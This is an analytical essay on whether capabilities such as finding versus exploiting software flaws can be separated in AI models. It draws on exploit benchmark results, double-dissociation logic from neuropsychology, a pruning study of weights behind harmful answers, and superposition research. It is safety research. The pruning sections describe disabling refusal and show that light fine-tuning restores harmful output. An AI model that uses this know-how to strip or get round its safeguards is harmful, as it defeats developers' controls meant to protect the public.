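Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the same improvements had made Mythos Preview better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. They said nobody had explicitly trained it to do either, and attributed both gains to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. In terms of the one-factor model, they were claiming that $g$ went up. Their claim leaves open whether patching and exploiting also have specific parts, and their figures suggest that the two abilities grew unevenly. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was already good at finding and fixing flaws, but it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

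Later that month Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. If finding and exploiting flaws depended entirely on general ability, such efforts could succeed only by making the whole model worse. According to The Decoder, the model's accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. A successful selective reduction would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary release if most of the new training had nothing to do with security. The only way to tell which happened would be to compare Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without those efforts.

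The most detailed comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which covers three tests with the safeguards switched off:

- In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. It has to find a flaw without any hint about where to look and then do as much with it as it can. Causing a crash earns a low score, and taking control of the program earns full marks.
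- In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and tries to turn one into a working exploit. There are 250 attempts.
- ExploitBench supplies 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It counts how many of 16 steps towards a complete exploit the model achieves.

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
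| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average steps, with prompts to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Anthropic concludes from the first two tests that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and considerably worse at exploiting them. Only the OSS-Fuzz test supports the claim about finding flaws, because the Firefox test gives the model the crashes at the start. Partial success on the Firefox test is an early stage of exploitation. None of the three tests measures patching, so they bear only indirectly on the April statement.

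Opus 5's weakness at exploits can't be explained entirely by the fact that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on security tasks. Carlini and colleagues said much the same about Mythos Preview's training, yet that model did much better, producing full exploits in 70.8% of its Firefox attempts when Anthropic reran the test for the Opus 4.8 system card.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did not find the same gap when it ran an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated computer networks. It judged the model similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed the first network in eight of ten attempts. On average, it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 on the second network and more on the third. Its best attempt on the second went one step further than any model had gone before. The institute built these networks around common weaknesses such as outdated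 software and reused passwords. Attacking them probably requires persistence and planning more than the intricate work of exploiting a modern browser, so "exploiting flaws" may itself be too coarse a description.

### One ability and harder tasks

In every row of the table, Mythos 5 comes first, Opus 5 second and Opus 4.8 last. We would expect this order if the three models differed in a single ability and full exploits were simply harder than crashes.

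Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and failing any step ruins the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time will finish $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, of its exploits. One that succeeds 90% of the time will finish $0.90^{10}$, or 35%. The same two models would score 98% and 90% on a one-step test, so the gap between them grows from 8 points to 47, even though they differ only in their success rate per step.

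We can run this calculation backwards on the Firefox results. If a full exploit took ten equally hard steps, the success rates of 8.8%, 52.4% and 88.4% would correspond to about 78%, 94% and 99% per step. In real attempts, steps differ in difficulty and a model can go back and try again. But the example shows that a modest difference in one ability can produce a large difference in how often models complete the exploit.

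*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one numerical scale. A model scores well on benchmarks far below its position on the scale and badly on those far above it. Two models can therefore score about the same on an easy benchmark but very differently on a hard one.

Exploits do seem to have steps like this. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, describe ExploitBench as a ladder. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress beyond the lower rungs. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser's next line of defence. It produced complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model produced one in the standard set-up.

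A single ability could explain the ladder, but it isn't the only possible explanation. If each rung required only a little more of the same ability, we might expect models to drop out gradually. But Cheng and colleagues found what they call a "capability cliff", a place where nearly all the models stopped. The cliff could be one very hard step, or it could be where models need a skill that the lower rungs didn't require.

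### Why a reversal of order would be stronger evidence

Psychologists address this problem with state-trace analysis. They plot each test-taker as a point, with the score on one test on the horizontal axis and the score on the other on the vertical axis. If a single ability determines both scores, and more of it never lowers either score, then all the points lie on one curve that never turns downwards. The curve can be steep in some places and flat in others, so two test-takers can differ a lot on one test and only a little on the other even if they differ in only one ability.

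A reversal, where one model scores higher on one task and the other scores higher on a second, proves that at least two things differ between the models. Suppose model A finds 80% of flaws and exploits 30%, while model B finds 70% and exploits 50%. If a single ability determined both scores, A would have more of it because it finds more flaws, and B would have more of it because it exploits more. These can't both be true. This reasoning uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even though benchmark points are not units of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the other way around.

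The absence of a reversal is much weaker evidence. Three models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests one time in six. If two distinct abilities were correlated at 0.81, as in the one-factor example, and scores followed a bell curve, any two models would rank in the same order on both about 80% of the time. Finding could also be a prerequisite for exploiting, which would tend to keep the orders aligned.

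Adding Mythos Preview to the comparison produces a possible reversal. Anthropic tested it for the Opus 4.8 system card, two system cards being the source of the numbers here:

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 12 | 4 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 70.8% | 52.4% |
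| ExploitBench: average steps, with prompts to keep trying | 9.90 | 10.14 |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found more flaws and Mythos Preview exploited more of them, a pattern that a single ability can't explain. But the gap in finding flaws is only 2.7 percentage points, and the sampling error on that difference is about 2 points. If the models were equally good at full exploits, a split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 4 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Small counts produce odd results elsewhere too. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three OSS-Fuzz targets and the newer Opus 4.8 on none, although Opus 4.8 did better on the Firefox test.

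On ExploitBench, however, Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview at exploiting. Anthropic allowed more time per attempt in the Opus 5 tests than the benchmark usually does, but Opus 4.8 scored nearly the same in both system cards (5.45 and 5.56), so the extra time may not have mattered much. If two models change order from one exploitation test to another, a change of order between finding and exploiting is weaker evidence of a difference between those two abilities.

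A near-tie can be almost as informative as a reversal. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored on practically the same share of OSS-Fuzz targets. If a single ability explains both finding and exploiting, and that share still rises with ability at this level, the two models should produce about equal numbers of full exploits. Opus 5 produced 4 and Mythos 5 produced 13. The single-ability theory can hold only if scores on finding have reached a plateau because the remaining fifth of the targets are too hard for any of these models. This is quite possible, since Mythos Preview also stopped just short of 80%. A harder test of finding would decide the matter. One ability would be enough to explain the results if Mythos 5 pulled well ahead on that test, but not if the two models still tied.

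### Opus 5 and Fable 5

General benchmarks might provide a different reversal. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Opus 5 is behind Mythos 5 at exploits but ahead of Fable 5 on several tests of other work. Opus 5 scored 70.6% to Fable 5's 66.1% on operating a computer, 26.0% to 17.4% on automating business tasks, and 43.3% to 33.8% on FrontierBench, a set of difficult science and engineering problems.

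The FrontierBench results do not establish a reversal, because Fable 5's safety classifiers can pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran FrontierBench itself, this happened in 26% of Fable 5's trials and 4% of Opus 5's. Fable 5 averaged 33.7%, Opus 5 44.4% and Opus 4.8 18.7%. If Fable 5's affected trials went about as well as Opus 4.8's usually do, its other trials would have averaged about 39%, still below Opus 5. If every affected trial failed, the others would have averaged about 45.5%, slightly above Opus 5. The affected problems may also have been unusually hard or easy.

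The classifiers are a less obvious explanation for the lead on business tasks. ARY News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with new Opus safeguards* reported that Anthropic expected the safeguards to activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate on a particular benchmark can be far from that average, as FrontierBench shows. Running Mythos 5 on the same tasks would avoid this problem. Anthropic used Mythos 5 in place of Fable 5 on a test of professional medical questions, where it beat Opus 5 by 66.0% to 59.8%, as it also did on exploits.

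Even if confirmed, this reversal would show only that business tasks and exploits do not depend on a single ability, which few people would find surprising. To show that finding flaws and exploiting them are different abilities, we would need a reversal between those two.

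## Can impairing one capability and sparing another show that they are separate?

Comparing scores across models does not settle whether finding flaws and exploiting them are one ability, because the models differ in many other ways. A researcher can avoid that problem by damaging part of a single model and testing what it can still do. Neuropsychologists reasoned this way about people with brain injuries long before anyone tried it on language models, and they have argued for decades about what the results prove.

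### Two patients with opposite memory problems

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. Davies's *Double Dissociation* traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced it in 1955, and describes a classic pair of patients.

Surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of patient HM's brain. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five backwards, so his short-term memory was intact. The leading theory of the 1960s allowed for this, because it held that information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Under that theory, damage could destroy long-term memory alone, but damage to short-term memory should harm both.

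Patient KF did not fit the theory. After a severe head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits, yet he scored normally on tests of storing new material in long-term memory. Psychologist Tim Shallice called this "theoretically impossible" when his fellow psychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to him. The two cases moved opinion towards models in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

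HM's case alone could not have shown this. When damage impairs one capability and spares another, the spared capability may be a prerequisite for the impaired one, or the impaired task may just be harder. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. The difference in difficulty can explain this result without separate brain systems for simple and complex mazes. Similarly, if deleting some weights halves a model's exploit score but doesn't change its patching score, exploits may just be the harder task and the first to suffer from any damage.

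### How a single system can produce a double dissociation

A second patient with the opposite pattern does not always solve the problem. Davies sets out an argument of Shallice's, which the following invented scores illustrate:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 90 | 70 |
| Patient with severe damage | 10 | 40 |

One patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the other does the reverse. Damage to a single system could produce all four scores if, as damage increases, performance on task 1 holds up at first and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. The patient with milder damage would then outscore the other on both tasks. We can exclude this explanation only if each patient outscores the other on one task. Such a reversal in who scores higher would also be strong evidence in a comparison of models.

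Even a reversal rules out a single cause only if more of that cause never worsens performance on either task. If two drivers differ only in caution, the cautious one will have fewer accidents and the reckless one will arrive sooner, so each beats the other at something. Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988 and returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Kadlec and van Rooij explain that the test is for a "reversed association", which logically implies at least two processes. This pattern requires a third case. If another driver is slower than the cautious one and also has more accidents, the drivers must differ in something besides caution.

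Showing that two processes exist still doesn't show how much the two abilities have in common. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. The same system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might infer from these cases that people have a separate system for each. Chater also points out that two tasks can be impaired separately even if they use the same parts, as long as one task has a back-up strategy. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write well with it, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

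Computer models have produced similar cases. In Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), a small neural network learned to pronounce words by way of their meanings. One set of connections used the letters to make a first guess at the meaning, and a set of feedback connections refined it. Every word used both sets. Removing 20% of the first set mainly harmed the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the feedback connections did more harm to concrete words. The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning, so feedback could correct a poor first guess at a concrete word, but reading these words also depended more on the feedback. Both patterns occur in human patients. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* cites one patient who could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, and another who could read 36% of concrete words and 55%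 of abstract ones.

Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, found the effect in a simpler network with two layers of connections. They trained ten versions of the network and randomly damaged ten copies of each. Removing connections between sound and meaning produced both patterns of impairment, whether they removed 10% or 80% of them.

Two networks with damage to the same pathway can develop opposite problems by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this point about a network with a single route from input to output, where the apparent dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Davies describes a later experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow on a network that formed plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 copies of the network and removed a random 1% of the connections from each. By their strictest criterion, 126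 copies lost the irregular verbs but kept the regular ones, and one lost the regular verbs but kept the irregular ones.

### What a dissociation can still establish

Bullinaria replies that many of these results come from the small size of the networks. In a small network, one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module by itself. As Bullinaria added units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, in which irregular items were always impaired first. The network Plaut studied had only ten units in each intermediate layer. But Bullinaria doesn't dismiss Plaut's result, because the two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. They disagree about whether to call those sets modules.

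Davies makes a more general reply, which is that a double dissociation was never supposed to be a proof. It is evidence, and its strength depends on how much more probable it is under one theory than under the other. In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, the chance that two randomly chosen copies would form a double dissociation was

$$2 \times \frac{126}{13{,}720} \times \frac{1}{13{,}720},$$

or about 1.3 in a million. If a network with two separate routes would produce such a pair more often, finding one favours the theory of two routes. This calculation assumes that nobody went looking for the pair, however. A researcher who examined all 13,720 copies and reported only the most striking two would have found a double dissociation in a network with one route.

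Recovery can also exaggerate a dissociation. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and found only a small difference in its performance on different types of word. After they retrained it, the difference became a strong dissociation. Neuropsychologists usually see patients who have had time to recover, so the dissociations they observe may be larger than those the injury first caused.

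Several of these problems are easier to handle in AI models. Researchers can damage fresh copies of the same model as often as they like, record exactly what they removed, test each damaged copy before any retraining, and compare the result with random damage of the same size.

Chater's and Plaut's objections also matter less to a developer, who needs independent control of two capabilities more than separate mechanisms for them. If writing exploits and writing patches used the same mechanisms except for one tiny part that only exploits needed, Chater would be right that they were not two systems. But the developer could still delete that part to stop the model from writing exploits while leaving it able to write patches.

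### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parts of this kind. Their main experiments used three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion. They searched each model for weights that it needs to answer harmful requests but not to do ordinary work. They then set those weights to zero, which is called pruning, and tested the pruned models.

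They first disabled refusal and collected each model's answers to 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed the loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}),$$

which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. They then gave every weight $W$ a signed importance score, averaged over all the examples:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}.$$

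The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score $I(W)$ of −0.1, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores are therefore candidates for pruning, and weights with positive scores are kept. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly and that each weight acts alone, so the pruned model must be tested to measure the actual effect.

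Many of the candidates will also matter for harmless work, because a harmful answer needs grammar and facts like any other. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored all the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers. This time they ignored the sign, in order to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. If $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers and $S_{\text{benign}}(p)$ is the top fraction $p$ for ordinary ones, they pruned the weights that are in the first set but not in the second:

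$$S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p).$$

Orgad and colleagues tried various values of $p$ and $q$ and kept those that best reduced harmful answers without much reducing accuracy on trivia questions. The selected weights made up between about 0.0005% and 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. These weights can't produce harmful answers on their own, since the model stopped working when the researchers deleted all the others.

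### The effect on harmful and ordinary answers

An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how far they complied with a harmful request and how specific and relevant they were. In a test with refusal disabled, pruning cut the average score by 82% in the Llama model and by 95% and 91% in the two Qwen models, while lowering trivia scores by no more than 5 percentage points.

Those figures overstate the effect of pruning, because they come from the same collection of requests that supplied the examples for scoring the weights, and from the best of many settings. On a separate set of 150 requests, again with refusal disabled, the pruned Llama model scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the original. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning still had a large effect, but two of the three models kept much of their ability to give harmful answers.

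When the pruned models failed, they often produced broken text or kept repeating a character. But the Llama and smaller Qwen models still answered trivia questions about as fluently as before, so pruning had not made the models incoherent in general. Accuracy in both fell by about 4 points on trivia and by 4 or 5 on a group of reasoning tests. Instruction following fell the most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

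Two controls make it unlikely that just any deletion of this size would have had the same effect. Pruning random weights, matched for number and location in the model, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-highest-scoring group of weights reduced harmful answers, but by less. The random control also addresses the concern from Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment that someone who tries enough ways of damaging a model will find a dissociation by chance.

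As another control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method could separate any ability from any other by using it to look for the weights behind factual recall. They could not remove these weights without also reducing harmful answers, which declined roughly in proportion to accuracy on trivia. We would expect this if harmful answers depend on factual recall or on something it relies on. But the procedure protected the weights that mattered for ordinary instructions and not those that mattered for harmful answers, so a search designed to remove facts and keep harmful answers might have separated the two better.

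### Transfer between types of harm

Orgad and colleagues also chose weights using one type of harm and tested the pruned model on another. For example, pruning weights chosen using requests about malware, excluding any that also involved the harm being tested, substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia.

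Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different knowledge. If pruning a model to impair one also impairs the other, the pruning has probably not removed knowledge of malware. The weights that both rely on seem to have more to do with answering the kind of request that models learn to refuse. This limits what we can conclude about computer security from the experiment. The tests of ordinary ability included writing code but not finding or patching flaws, so they don't show whether a model that lost its skill at exploits would still be able to patch flaws.

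### Trade-off curves before and after alignment training

If the shared weights are connected with refusal, the separation should depend on alignment training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, including what it refuses. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning progressively more weights in models at different stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers they found for a given loss of accuracy on trivia, in percentage points.

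| Model and stage | Able to refuse, loss up to 5 | Able to refuse, loss up to 20 | Refusal disabled, loss up to 5 | Refusal disabled, loss up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained only | 47.5% | 57.2% | – | – |
| Llama 8B, aligned | 92.2% | 94.9% | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no explicit safety training | 65.5% | 90.4% | 12.2% | 52.8% |
| OLMo 7B, pretrained only | 37.1% | 61.5% | – | – |
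| OLMo 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 92.2% | 38.5% | 55.1% |
| OLMo 7B, after preference training | 98.0% | 98.0% | 83.1% | 97.9% |
| OLMo 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 99.1% | 72.8% | 97.8% |

In the pretrained Llama model, the harmful score fell by little more than half even when the trivia score was allowed to drop by as much as 20 points, so the two abilities look heavily entangled. In the aligned version, most of the harmful score could be removed with a 5-point drop in trivia.

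OLMo is useful because its developers published the model at each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, seemed to make harmful answers easy to remove by pruning. Most of this effect disappeared with refusal disabled, so pruning had mainly made the model refuse more. The deeper separation between capabilities appeared after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

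Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training reorganises the model so that harmful answers depend on fewer weights. The evidence is good but not decisive, because a model at a later stage has also had more training of every kind. They acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the two causes. The pretrained Qwen models are an awkward case for this conclusion, because they already separated well (about 93% for 5 points). But they also refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases before any pruning, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal.

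How separable the abilities were also depended on the model's size. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters they were inseparable. At 7 billion they could be separated, but with significant side effects, and at 14 and 32 billion the side effects were smallest. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that size.

### Producing harmful answers and refusing to

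The experiment also produced a double dissociation between giving harmful answers and refusing to give them. In the Llama model, pruning the harmful-answer weights cut the harmful score from 0.55 to 0.04, while the refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Disabling refusal instead lowered the refusal rate to around 10% and left the model fully able to give harmful answers, with a harmful score above 0.7.

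Those two results could have a single cause, just as caution could explain both drivers. If a model had one general willingness to comply, lowering it would produce more refusals and fewer harmful answers, and raising it would do the opposite. The third case is evidence against this explanation. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the harmful-answer weights and disabled refusal in the same model, it still gave far fewer usable harmful answers, whereas greater willingness should have produced more of them. The broken text is also hard to explain as reluctance.

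The models could still discuss harm after pruning, though less well. A grader rated their explanations of why a request was harmful on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for the Llama model and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. The Llama model still recognised nearly every harmful request, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2% before pruning.

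Other pairs of abilities were harder to separate. Disabling refusal also damaged the models' explanations. One explanation from the smaller Qwen model was that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Orgad and colleagues found no way to remove the Llama model's ability to detect harmful requests without ruining its trivia answers and fluency. In the smaller Qwen model, they could remove this ability and leave most of the others intact.

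### The cost to harmless requests on nearby topics

Trivia questions are very unlike the requests a model would refuse, so testing on them can understate the damage pruning does. Orgad and colleagues therefore wrote a set of harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The Llama model refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one apologised first 73% of the time and the larger one 46%.

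In the same pruned Llama model, the two capabilities therefore look separable if the benign one is trivia and badly entangled if it is financial advice. A security company would care about the second kind of result, because finding and patching security flaws is about as close to a refused topic as harmless work can be.

### What fine-tuning brought back

To count as separable, the harmful ability also has to stay removed. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, and this largely restored their harmful answers. But under a stricter grader, which rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, the pruned models still scored lower than unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. Some of the pruned models' answers had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful reply but little usable content.

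This is better evidence that the knowledge survived than the models' explanations of harm are. As when a little fine-tuning undoes refusal training, the examples could hardly have supplied the details of so many harmful subjects, so most of those details must still have been in the weights after pruning. (Work on unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge itself, has to pass the same test.)

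Orgad and colleagues separated the production of harmful answers, not the knowledge behind them, from ordinary abilities. The pruned models lost some capability, since they often failed at harmful tasks even when they could not refuse. But the ability returned after very little training, so it had been suppressed rather than removed. Someone who could only send requests to a pruned model would get fewer usable harmful answers, while someone who had the weights could recover most of the lost ability.

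## Are two capabilities one if they share neurons, features or circuits?

Orgad and colleagues judged their pruned models by what the models could still do. Researchers can also look inside a model and check whether two abilities use the same parts. If a model used the same neurons to write exploits and to write patches, that wouldn't prove that removing one ability must also remove the other, because one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes and there is often more than one good description of what goes on inside a model.

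### How a model stores more features than it has dimensions

A neuron is a unit that computes a single number from its inputs. The activations of a layer with 4,096 neurons are therefore 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Some neurons in image models stand for one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents as directions in this space. A feature's direction can line up with a single neuron or involve thousands of them.

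*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for the mixtures. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but many more features than that may be useful to a model. The model can store the extra features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works best when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

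They demonstrated it with a small network that squeezes $n$ features into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b).$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the features, $h$ is the compressed version of $x$, and $x'$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from $h$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^T$ measures how far $h$ points in each feature's direction, $b$ shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes $x'$ as close as possible to $x$, with more weight on the important features.

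Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when each one was absent more often. When every feature was usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

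Measuring one feature also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes all negative interference, and a negative $b$ can remove small positive interference too.

Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how far their results would generalise to real networks. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and compared the directions that the models use to predict tokens. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. A token is much simpler than a capability, so we can't infer from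 this how much the features behind two capabilities overlap.

Liu and colleagues also changed the amount of superposition in toy networks by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, while the features and their frequencies stayed the same. Two features may therefore overlap much more in one model than in another because the models' developers trained them differently.

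### What deleting one feature does to the others

The simplest case of superposition has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The three directions each have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between any two is $-\tfrac12$. Liu and colleagues use a formula for the smallest possible overlap, which shows that no three such directions in a plane can overlap less.

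If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three measurements are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, recovering the original strengths exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, their measurements are only $\tfrac12$ each, and if all three are present at that strength, they cancel out. But if each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 3 of every 10,000 inputs.

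Now suppose that a researcher deletes feature 1 by removing the part of every activation that lies along its direction:

$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot W_1)\,W_1.$$

This turns $W_2$ into $(0, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which has 75% of its original squared length, so the network now measures feature 2 at 0.75 instead of 1. The same happens to feature 3. The three features are distinct, yet deleting one weakened each of the others by a quarter. So even if deleting what seems to be the direction for one ability also harms another, the two may still be distinct.

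If the cosine between two directions is $c$, deleting one removes a fraction $c^2$ of the other's squared length. That fraction is 1% for a cosine of 0.1, 25% for 0.5, and 81% for 0.9.

Some of this damage is easy to repair. If the researcher multiplies what is left of each activation by $\tfrac43$, features 2 and 3 measure 1 again when they appear alone, and feature 1 still measures 0. On a trade-off curve, the features would look entangled if deletion were the only intervention allowed, but much closer to separable if rescaling were also allowed.

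The repair fails when features 2 and 3 appear together. Each measured $\tfrac12$ before the deletion, but their remaining parts point in exactly opposite directions and cancel out. A benign test would hardly detect this loss unless it often needed both features together.

The toy example exaggerates the interference we should expect in a large model. Two random directions in a space with $m$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/m$. With 4,096 dimensions, deleting one direction would remove about 0.02% of an unrelated feature's squared length, and deleting 400 would remove about 10%. Superposition can therefore explain small losses spread over many abilities. But if deleting a single direction badly damages one ability, that ability usually relies on that direction or a closely related one.

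However, these are averages, and rare features may overlap with others more than common ones do, as they did in the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained. Some harmful abilities may well depend on rare features. The loss in squared length also doesn't measure the drop in performance, since a model's later layers might compensate for a loss of 25% or fail after a loss of 1%.

### Levels of modularity

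Since features need not line up with neurons, two abilities could use all the same neurons and still be separable. For example, in a layer with two neurons, ability A might depend on the sum of their activations and ability B on the difference. Switching off either neuron would damage both abilities equally. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis carries the sum and the other the difference, so we can delete either axis and damage only the ability that depends on it.

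Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a test with three levels:

- A network has unit-level modularity if the two abilities depend on separate sets of neurons.
- It has orthogonal modularity if some rotation of the axes puts the abilities on separate sets of axes.
- It has linear modularity if some reversible linear map does so. Such a map can also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles.

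Each level includes the one before. At each level, the researchers searched for the best way to divide the transformed activations into a block for A, a block for B and a remainder. To test the division in small networks, they set one block to zero, undid the transformation, and let the network carry on with its task. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big\{0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(k_A, k_B)\big\}.$$

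Here $s_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A from deleting A's own block, and $k_A$ is the drop from deleting B's block. $s_B$ and $k_B$ are defined the same way for task B. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are 60 and 50 percentage points, and $k_A$ and $k_B$ are 10 and 5, the index is 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40.

Their main test used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments. One task is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. These two tasks share no computation. Some networks used the softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

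| Level of separation | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Both kinds of network scored above 95% on all the tasks, yet a researcher who only switched off individual neurons in the tanh networks could easily have concluded that the two abilities were inseparable. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. The score of 0.70 in the softplus column must therefore mean that the search missed the best map. Other poor results may also reflect the search and not the network.

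Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map can separate any two tasks by trying it on pairs that share computation, such as comparing two stimuli shown together and comparing two shown with a delay between them. The index for these pairs never rose above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

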